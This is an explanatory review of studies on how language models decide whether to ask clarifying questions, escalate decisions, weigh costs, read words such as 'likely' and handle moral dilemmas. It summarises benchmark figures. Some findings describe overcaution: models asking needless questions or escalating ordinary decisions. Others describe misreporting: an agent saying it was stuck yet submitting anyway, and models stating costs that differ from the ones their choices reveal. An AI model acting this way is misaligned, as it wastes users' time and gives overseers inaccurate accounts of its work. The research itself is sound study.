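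Some models ask too many clarifying questions once a conversation is under way. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models would answer or ask again after a simulated user had replied to a clarifying question. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 96.6% of the time when the reply was precise, which was the right choice, but asked again only 36.5% of the time when the reply was vague and it should have asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered after 36.8% of precise replies and asked again after 94.8% of vague ones. Each model did well with one kind of user mainly because it tended to make the same choice with every kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking 85.5% of the time even after the user had declined to clarify.

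### Gaps that appear during a task

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor, may not find an ambiguity until it is well into the work. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (April 2026) released 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick they must be. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing information if the question addresses one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

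Asking all clarifying questions at the start doesn't work well. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone.

The benchmark's main measure combines precision P, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, with recall R, the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

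The table applies it to three invented agents working on a task with four gaps.

| Questions asked | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The measure penalizes agents both for asking no questions and for asking too many. But a correct solution requires resolving every gap, so the agent that asks 50 questions is the only one that could complete the task, and it gets the lowest score. Elfeki and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent solves a task in at least one of three attempts. These are the results for the database tasks.

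| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |

The fall from 91% to 38% makes Claude look worse at noticing gaps than it was. An agent with an independent 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 15% of its attempts (0.62⁴). Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 38%, the same as Claude's actual result. The two GPT models, by contrast, missed most of the gaps.

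All four models did worse on the programming tasks, solving between 2% and 12% of them and resolving at most 38% of the gaps. Elfeki and colleagues think this is because models know so many common programming patterns that they can always find a plausible way to fill a gap.

The researchers also had a model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often. In 45% of its failures to follow the task's requirements, Claude wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Trivia questions showed a similar gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, but here the model noticed the problem without being prompted to look for one.

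Training can improve both precision and recall. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, plus a final reward for the share of gaps found. Even without the final reward, asking a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model probably learned something more general than which details database users tend to omit.

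Newer agents score much higher. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page ranked Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 4.3%. These scores appear to be the shares of all tasks solved. They don't show whether the newer agents choose their questions better or just ask more of them.

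Every task in the benchmark is missing information, so the benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would ask unnecessary questions when a user's instructions are complete. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* by giving agents either a full description of a software bug or a summary without the details. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions.

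| Model and encouragement | Asked when details were missing | Asked when the description was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, weak | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, weak | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, strong | 0% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 more selective about when it asked, while Llama asked about nearly everything. A test with only incomplete descriptions would have ranked Llama first. The experiment had no version with only irrelevant details removed, so Claude may have been responding partly to how short the summaries were.

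### How much each question gains

*LHAW* (February 2026) also counts the questions agents need to ask to recover from missing information. It removes details from tasks involving software tools, office work and code repair, producing 285 altered tasks. A simulated user can supply the missing details. The table shows the share of attempts in which each agent asked at least one question.

| Model | Software tools | Office work | Code repair |
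|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Gain per question is the increase in success rate, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions asked. When the user was available, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on the software-tool tasks rose by 32 points and it asked 186 questions, a gain of about 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2's success rate also rose by 32 points, but it asked many more questions, so its gain per question was only 0.07 points.

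By this measure, GPT-5.2 asks too many questions, at least on the software-tool tasks. A language model's review of the attempts supports this. Among attempts with at least one question, the review found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's, 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It also found that the Gemini models had failed to ask something necessary in 27–31% of their attempts in this group. That range probably understates how often they asked too little, because it excludes attempts with no questions.

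An agent that asks one question and gains 4 points has a higher gain per question than one that asks ten and gains 30, but most users would prefer the second if each question took only a few seconds. On code repair, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

When the researchers also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was, it reached a larger share of the intermediate goals.

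| User | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Supervisor waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 62 additional questions between the first two rows added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 each. The next 80 added 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. Claude therefore seems to have dropped some of its less useful questions when interruptions were disruptive, but it also dropped some useful ones.

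A vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents to handle than a missing detail. An omission is sometimes easy to notice, whereas a vague phrase can lead them to guess confidently which file the user means.

### Passing a decision to a person

An agent can also hand over the whole decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, call this escalation and compare its cost with the cost of a mistake. If a person's time costs L, a wrong decision costs W, and the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The agent should escalate when this is more than L, which means when

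p < 1 − L / W.

If a mistake is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, an agent should act only if its accuracy is above 75% (1 − 1/4). An agent that is right 70% of the time should escalate, and one that is right 80% of the time should act.

In April 2026 the researchers reported testing eight models from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted decisions that people had made, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. Each model then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a signal, a sentence describing a pattern in the data and its reliability. One signal was that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved.

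Every model escalated less when the signal was more reliable, but some were far more cautious than others. The estimated threshold, meaning the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time, was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were so cautious that their estimates were above 100%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt didn't say how serious a mistake would be.

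The next experiment measured how often two models made the better choice when, unlike in the previous experiment, they were told that a wrong answer would be four times as bad as escalating.

| Prompt and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

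Qwen evidently needed both to be given the cost and to have room to reason about it. After further training on worked examples of the calculation, it made the better choice almost every time when it had the signal. Without the signal, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, typically 75–85%. It then did the arithmetic correctly, but at the four-to-one cost ratio it was right only 48–68% of the time.

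DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models they could test escalated 68–98% of these dilemmas with a signal and 71–100% without one. The researchers conclude that the models recognise that such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer.

General caution explains at least part of this, since Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B also escalated most ordinary decisions. Low accuracy could also justify escalating, because even with the signal, the models predicted people's choices correctly only 61–70% of the time, which would call for escalation in any task with a 75% threshold.

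Two results suggest that the models treated moral dilemmas differently from other tasks. Qwen3.5-9B usually acted on other tasks when it was at least 56% accurate, but it escalated 68% of the dilemmas even though it was 61% accurate on them. When the signal raised Mixtral's accuracy from 39.5% to 65.1%, its escalation rate rose slightly, from 93.5% to 96.5%. A later section covers requests for more facts about a dilemma, which are different from escalation.

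### When to state an assumption instead of asking

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask, or it can choose the most likely reading and tell the user what it assumed. Suppose a user writes "Prepare a message to the team about the delay", and there is an 80% chance they mean the design team and a 20% chance they mean the sales team. Answering a clarifying question would take the user two minutes.

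If the agent only drafts the message and notes that it has assumed the design team, the user can fix a wrong guess in about a minute. The expected time lost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If it also sends the message, a wrong guess might take 30 minutes to fix. The expected time lost is then 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask first. Stating the assumption after sending the message would help little.

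The user also has to notice the assumption. If they overlook it half the time and send the draft to the wrong team, the expected time lost by drafting rises to 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30) = 3.1 minutes, and asking becomes better again. A short note about the assumption is therefore much more useful at the top of a draft than on page nine.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this kind of comparison into a system called REVOIR. It lists several things the user might want, with a weight for each, and simulates how the user would answer a possible question. It then estimates how much the answer would improve the result, and asks only if asking is worth more than acting immediately. When the user can correct the agent afterwards, REVOIR counts the correction as another source of information.

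In a test with ambiguous trivia questions and Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. On simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. These results may overstate the benefit of acting first, because the simulated user in the trivia test could correct any answer that misread the question. A real user who doesn't know the answer might not notice the mistake.

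Longer reasoning alone didn't produce this behavior. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at the higher levels of reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think models use the additional reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they have understood the request.

A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. If the same message would suit both teams and the user will choose the recipients, the model doesn't need to ask which team they mean. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies this idea to customer-service agents by having a model list only the possible answers that would change what the agent does. An agent should also look for the information itself before asking. In the software tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and learned nearly as much from about four questions per task as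 Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

A record of assumptions helps only if someone acts on it. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent that prepared engineering design problems asked 45 questions about tasks whose descriptions were already complete. When it was allowed to ask only about details it had marked as assumed, it stopped asking those questions but lost three correct results, because it didn't ask about the assumptions it had marked. Showing users the marked assumptions before any step that is hard to undo would let them make corrections even if the agent didn't ask.

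## Decisions with vague odds or withheld costs

An agent deciding whether to act or call for help weighs a possible mistake against a person's time. Many other decisions involve two possible mistakes, acting when there is no need and failing to act when there is. The right choice depends on how likely it is that action is needed and how bad each mistake would be. A prompt can leave out how bad one of the mistakes would be, or give the probability only as a word such as "likely".

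### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a university adviser is deciding whether to give a student extra support. If the student would have stayed anyway, the support is a false alarm and wastes an amount F. If the adviser holds back and the student drops out, the miss costs M. When the probability of dropping out is p, the expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) × F
holding back: p × M

Acting is at least as good when (1 − p) × F ≤ p × M, which rearranges to

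p ≥ F / (F + M).

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, published in October 2026, gives an example in which unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The adviser should give support when the probability of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, or 0.091, so a 15% chance is high enough.

If the prompt doesn't give F, the cost of a false alarm, the model can't calculate the threshold. It would be 0.091 if F were 100, 0.5 if F were 1,000 and 0.9 if F were 9,000. The model can still say that the probability is 15% and that giving the student support is worthwhile if a false alarm costs less than about 176. The adviser wouldn't have a final decision, but would know to find out whether the cost is below that figure.

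### An irrelevant sentence in place of a cost

The experiment covered 20 subjects, including loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. For each of 200 cases, the researchers first asked a model for the probability of the event, without mentioning actions or costs. They then presented a decision about the same case in eight framings, including an intervention, an insurance purchase, a bet, and a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depended on the event.

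To test whether models detect a missing cost, the researchers gave both costs in half of the problems and withheld one or both in the rest, filling the space with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the student problem, for instance, they replaced the cost of an unneeded intervention with a sentence saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. This is a better control than simply deleting the cost, because the new sentence also contains a number. The model had to give a probability and identify whether the false-alarm cost, the miss cost, both or neither was missing. It was supposed to make a decision only if both costs were given.

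The 45 minutes are still somewhat relevant because an adviser's time is part of the cost of unnecessary support. It could be reasonable to assume that this time costs much less than a loss of 1,000. That assumption doesn't give an exact threshold, but a model that uses it hasn't overlooked the missing cost.

The six models were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When they had to answer without reasoning first, they correctly identified what, if anything, was missing in only 11% to 43% of the problems. The researchers conclude that the models rarely notice a withheld cost, but the scores also count errors on complete problems, which made up half of the set. A model that always chose "enough information" would have scored 50%. The model that scored 11% was right on at most 22% of the complete problems, and on the rest it must have reported a gap that wasn't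 there or given no usable answer. "Enough information" was always the last of the four options, so a preference for earlier options may have contributed.

Reasoning first or seeing a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87% accuracy. Fine-tuning on short answers raised accuracy to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to between 93% and 99.7% for the others. Some of the test problems used subjects and framings absent from the fine-tuning data, so the models hadn't just memorised particular problems.

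The models could still have learned a shortcut. In all eight framings, a sentence that gives a cost uses the phrase "leaves you [some amount] worse off" to compare one choice with the other, and none of the irrelevant sentences does. A model could respond to this phrase without taking into account why the cost matters. Stating the costs in several different ways would test for this.

### Three separate failures

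Suppose a model sees only the evidence and gives the student a 15% chance of dropping out. When it also sees the costs, it can fail in three ways. The replies below are invented.

| Failure | Costs in the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its belief when the stakes change | 100 and 1,000 | "40%, intervene" |
| Acts against its belief | 100 and 1,000 | "15%, hold back" |
| Misses the gap | Only the 1,000 | "15%, enough information, intervene" |

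A test that scored only the chosen action would overlook the first failure, because intervening is right at both 15% and 40%.

A model's stated probability varies somewhat from run to run, so the researchers estimated this noise and removed it from the measured change in belief. If the average change is 0.20 and noise alone would produce 0.09, the excess is √(0.20² − 0.09²), or about 0.18. For the original models answering directly, the excess was between 0.16 and 0.24. A shift of that size could turn 15% into more than 30% for the same student.

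The same models acted against the probability in their own reply in a quarter to a half of the complete problems. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this rate to 5–8% in Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models. Much of the failure therefore probably came from answering without working through the arithmetic.

Fine-tuning reduced both kinds of error. The researchers trained each model to repeat the probability it had given earlier and to choose the action with the lower expected cost. The training did not take into account whether the student actually dropped out. A model therefore counts as coherent if it gives a student who has failed every course a 2% chance of dropping out and then does not act.

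Models applied the costs about as well in new subjects as in familiar ones. But when an entire class of framings was new, those trained to answer directly still chose wrongly 16–43% of the time. Their beliefs stayed steady in new framings but shifted two to three times as much in new subjects.

Models fine-tuned to both look for missing costs and make the decision in a short answer misapplied the costs in 12–27% of the complete problems. The researchers therefore had one model check for missing costs and pass the problems it judged complete to another model trained only to decide. For five of the six base models, this pair gave a fully correct response in 88–99% of the problems.

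### Larger models and their unstated costs

Larger models seem to act more consistently on their beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of heart disease but diagnoses only one. If the probability reflects everything the model knows, the diagnosis shouldn't help predict which patient actually has it.

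Adding the models' decisions to their stated probabilities improved predictions of the true condition, which means the decisions reflected information that the probabilities left out. The error fell by only 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama. This measure isn't comparable with the error rates of the small models, but it suggests that the stated probabilities of stronger models are a fair guide to their decisions.

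The models' descriptions of their own priorities are less reliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the same models similar diagnosis tasks, with the option to defer, and calculated which costs would best explain their choices. They also asked the models to state the costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with a probability, gave the model's actual decision.

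| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks, which made their behavior there easy to predict. Even so, a model's stated costs were clearly a poor substitute for observing its decisions.

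The last column comes from prompts that included the probability the model had given in a separate conversation. The models deferred less with these prompts, even though they could have worked out the probability themselves, so an explicit statement of uncertainty can make a model more decisive. One possible reason is that adding a probability to a list of symptoms makes the prompt look like a calculation to finish rather than a case for a doctor.

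### Emergency triage without stated priorities

Newer models also make unstated trade-offs. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek V4 models, each at three levels of reasoning. In one case, a 58-year-old former smoker had red urine once that morning and now feels fine. The models estimated the probability that he needed emergency care. In a separate query, they gave a yes-or-no answer on whether he should go to the emergency department.

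Applying the cost rule in reverse shows how a model weighs the two kinds of error. A model that sends patients whenever its probability exceeds t treats a missed emergency as (1 − t) / t times as bad as an unnecessary visit. A threshold of 0.091 implies a ratio of ten, and a threshold of 0.5 implies a ratio of one. When the prompt gave no costs, the models weighted missed emergencies more heavily than unnecessary visits, but how much more varied with the model and its level of reasoning.

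Because the format allowed only yes or no, no model could point out that the costs were missing. A default is also reasonable here. Most people who ask whether they need emergency care would rather make an unnecessary trip than miss something serious, while nobody can guess the cost of a false alarm in an abstract bet. But users can't see which default they are getting. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask about priorities or state a cautious default.

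Such defaults can affect patients as much as a model's medical knowledge does. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly based on GPT-5-mini, caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergency patients to the emergency department. Other models in the comparison caught 94–100% of emergencies and sent 12–28% of non-emergency patients. All of the models ranked the cases well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time.

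The default doesn't explain the whole gap, since the service could have used GPT-5-mini's probabilities to catch more emergencies at the same rate of unnecessary visits. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 64 emergencies appear to be four cases, each in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex.

Weighting missed emergencies heavily doesn't guarantee safe decisions either, because the models apply that weight to their own probability estimates, which were mostly poorly calibrated. If the threshold is 0.091, a model that gives a real emergency a probability of 0.05 will miss it.

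The researchers also stated the costs, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed them when they could reason, but hardly responded otherwise. The two Claude models moved in the right direction, but less far than instructed. A sensible reluctance to send emergencies home could explain this when unnecessary visits were the worse mistake, but the models also fell short when a missed emergency was 100 times as bad, and following the instruction required more caution.

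### What "likely" and "doubtful" mean to a model

Advisers and doctors often give odds in words. Suppose an adviser writes that it is "doubtful" that a student will drop out, which people typically take to mean about a 20% chance. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, a model should recommend support unless the adviser meant less than 9.1%, so it has little reason to ask for a number. If unnecessary support cost 250 instead, the threshold would be exactly 20%, and the decision would depend on what the adviser meant by "doubtful".

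Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, compared how 94 people and ten models translate 14 such expressions into numbers. In a typical item, respondents read that Sonia believes it is unlikely to rain today, then estimated how probable Sonia thinks rain is. People typically put "likely" at 80% and "doubtful" at 20%. Seven of the ten models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, matched the most common human answers better than the average individual did. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that GPT-4's numbers for "almost certain" and "highly likely" were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

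The match was worse when the models had their own opinion about the statement. The six best models gave the same words a number 7 points higher on average when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap reached 49.5 points for "possible", and people showed a much smaller effect overall. The question was about what the speaker believed, so the models made the same kind of mistake as those that checked whether a user's belief was true when asked only to report it. A model should use what it knows if the question is how probable the event is.

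Newer models also follow human usage fairly closely. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 expressions on their own to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but their numbers were mostly a little higher. People's values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100, because people place "unlikely" further below 50 than they place "likely" above it. The models' values add up to about 96.

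The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. This difference may be due as much to the word's ambiguity as to the models, since some people take "possible" to mean barely above zero and others take it to mean about even odds. The human value based on the tests by Belem and colleagues is 60%, so the models' average is higher than one human value and lower than the other.

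Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models agree with themselves. They gave a model a random number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new conversation what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 ended up 4.5 points from the original number on average, Claude Opus 4.5 6.6 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 15 points. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B were off by about 27 points, slightly worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. Even if a model reads these words well, it may use them differently in its own answers, as Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*

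### Gambles with the odds in words

If a model treats "likely" as a 70% chance, replacing the number with the word shouldn't change how it gambles. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this using prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between risky options. In the paper's version, a gain of x has the value x^σ and a loss of x has the value −λx^σ. The parameter σ describes the chooser's attitude to risk, and λ describes loss aversion (how much more a loss counts than an equal gain). A third parameter, γ, describes how the chooser distorts probabilities.

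A coin toss that wins 150 or loses 100 shows what λ does if we ignore the other two parameters. Someone with a λ of 1.2 should accept, because 150 is more than 1.2 × 100. Someone with the human value of 2.63 should refuse, because the loss counts as 263.

The researchers first gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles with numerical odds, repeating each pair 256 times. The last column of the table shows the average gap between how often a model chose the safer option and how often the fitted theory predicted it would.

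| Chooser | Loss aversion (λ) | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| People, from an earlier study | 2.63 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.13 |

Even with numbers, the theory didn't describe Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 14B well enough for their parameters to mean much. A λ of 0.01, which would mean that losses hardly matter, is more likely a sign that the fitting procedure reached the limit of its allowed range. The same may be true of the 4.00 for GPT-5-mini.

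Next, the researchers found a number for each word by offering a choice between a numerical chance of a prize and a "likely" chance, for example, of the same prize. Suppose a model prefers the numerical chance in 40% of runs when it is 60%, and in 80% of runs when it is 70%. By interpolation, the model would choose each option half the time at 62.5%, so "likely" gets that value. The researchers then repeated the original gambles, replacing each numerical chance with the word whose value was closest for the model being tested.

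For most models, risk attitude (σ) stayed fairly stable, but loss aversion and probability distortion shifted more. Mistral 7B's parameters fluctuated widely and sometimes reached the edge of the range, while those of Qwen2.5 32B changed less. Prediction error rose for Qwen2.5 7B but fell for Qwen2.5 14B, so the words didn't always make the theory fit worse.

Part of the shift may come from imperfect matching. The researchers rescaled each pair of words so that their probabilities added to 100%, which would turn 40% and 80% into 33% and 67%. A model reading the words might not make this adjustment.

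The inferred numbers may also reflect a dislike of vagueness. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a choice between a known 50/50 gamble and a draw from an urn with an unspecified mix of red and black balls. Most of the models tested chose the known odds almost every time, far more often than people usually do. The expected prize is the same for both options if there is no reason to expect one colour over the other, so it doesn't explain the preference. A model with this preference might take "likely" to mean 80% but still accept a definite 65% chance instead. The gamble method would then record "likely" as 65%.

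These results limit what a test of gambles can show about a model's attitude to risk. If λ moves from 1.2 to 2.6 when "50%" becomes "about even", the model would go from accepting the coin toss to refusing it, even though the prizes and odds are the same. A claim that a model is loss-averse would therefore need to hold whether the odds are given in numbers or words, and Wang and colleagues recommend checking this before interpreting the parameters. They did not compare the models with a matched group of people, so the instability may not be unique to models. They also switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, so the results may not apply to models that are free to calculate them.

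## Moral dilemmas on which people hesitate

Users can usually supply a missing detail when asked. Moral dilemmas are harder to settle this way, because people who agree on all the facts may still weigh them differently. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, a model that immediately chooses a patient hasn't necessarily overlooked any information. Researchers have therefore compared models with people to see whether models hesitate over the same choices.

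Hesitation within a person is different from disagreement between people. Suppose 100 people must choose between two patients, and 50 choose each. They may all have been torn and could easily have chosen the other patient. Or half may firmly believe that the younger patient should come first, while the other half believe the opposite. A forced choice gives the same result either way. Researchers can tell these cases apart by letting people decline to choose, or by asking the same people again later.

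### Clear and contested scenarios in 2023

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a survey of 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of running them over. The other 680 are contested. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers call these scenarios "high-ambiguity", but the doubt is about which action is right. Each scenario has only one reading, so it isn't an ambiguous prompt in the sense used earlier.

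Annotators confirmed that the clear scenarios were clear. The researchers wrote 100 contested scenarios and used a language model to produce more, each with two unattractive actions. The "contested" label therefore doesn't show how evenly people would divide on these scenarios.

The survey covered 28 models, including GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2. Each scenario appeared in six forms, combining three ways of asking the question with two orders of the actions. For the contested scenarios, the researchers sampled ten answers per form, sorted them by the action they favoured, and averaged each action's share over the six forms. Because some models had refused to answer, the prompts included an instruction not to refuse. The results therefore measure how concentrated a model's answers were on one action, and give little evidence of whether it would otherwise abstain.

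Averaging alone can hide why a model looks undecided. The table shows a simplified example in which two invented models answer the question about the dying mother, with the actions in only two orders.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help, when that action comes first | 50% | 100% |
| Refuses to help, when that action comes second | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
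| Average entropy within each order | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Model A is undecided however the question is asked. Model B is completely decided each time, but it always picks whichever action comes first. The difference between the last two rows measures how much the form of the question changes the answer. The consistency score is 1 minus that difference, so Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 0.

Most of the models favoured the sensible action in the clear scenarios and divided their answers in the contested ones. Some of the smallest also divided their answers in the clear scenarios, so their divided answers in the contested ones don't show that they had detected a conflict. Seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models, usually had a clear preference even in contested scenarios. Their average entropy was about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. The four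 named here also tended to prefer the same actions as each other, and all four strongly favoured refusing to help a mother die.

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to contested cases. That is plausible, but most of the seven were also among the largest models in their families, so the survey can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of size.

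### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people directly by reusing choices from earlier studies with human participants, whereas MoralChoice didn't measure how often people hesitate over its scenarios. In the main experiment, two patients need the same kidney and differ in up to three attributes: age, drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 choices vary one attribute, and the other five involve a trade-off, such as between a younger patient and one with more dependents.

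Each model went through the 14 choices 60 times, with its earlier answers in the same run still visible. The table shows the share of responses that went against the majority choice.

| Respondents | Against the majority |
|---|---|
| People | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
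| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

Llama's 0.2% is two responses out of 840. "Majority" in the table almost certainly means each model's own most common answer, not the human majority. When the patients differed only in how many dependents they had, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer, unlike most people. If it did so consistently in even one of the 14 choices, it would differ from the human majority in at least 7.1% of its responses, more than the 6.2% in the table. The figures therefore show how often each model departed from its own most common answer, and a low figure doesn't mean a model agreed with people.

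These concentrated answers sometimes depended on the order of the prompt. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the choices. That swap didn't affect Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its preference changed in 43% of the choices when the 14 questions came in a different order. All of these changes occurred where the patients differed in dependents. Like Model B in the earlier table, a model can give the same answer nearly every time under one prompt and the opposite answer when an irrelevant detail changes.

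A second experiment suggests one reason why the models were so decisive. It combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits and two states of health into eight patient profiles, and compared every pair. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other attributes. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. The 289 human participants mostly put age first too, but could favour an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. A rule that always puts one attribute first never produces a close call, because the other attributes can never outweigh it.

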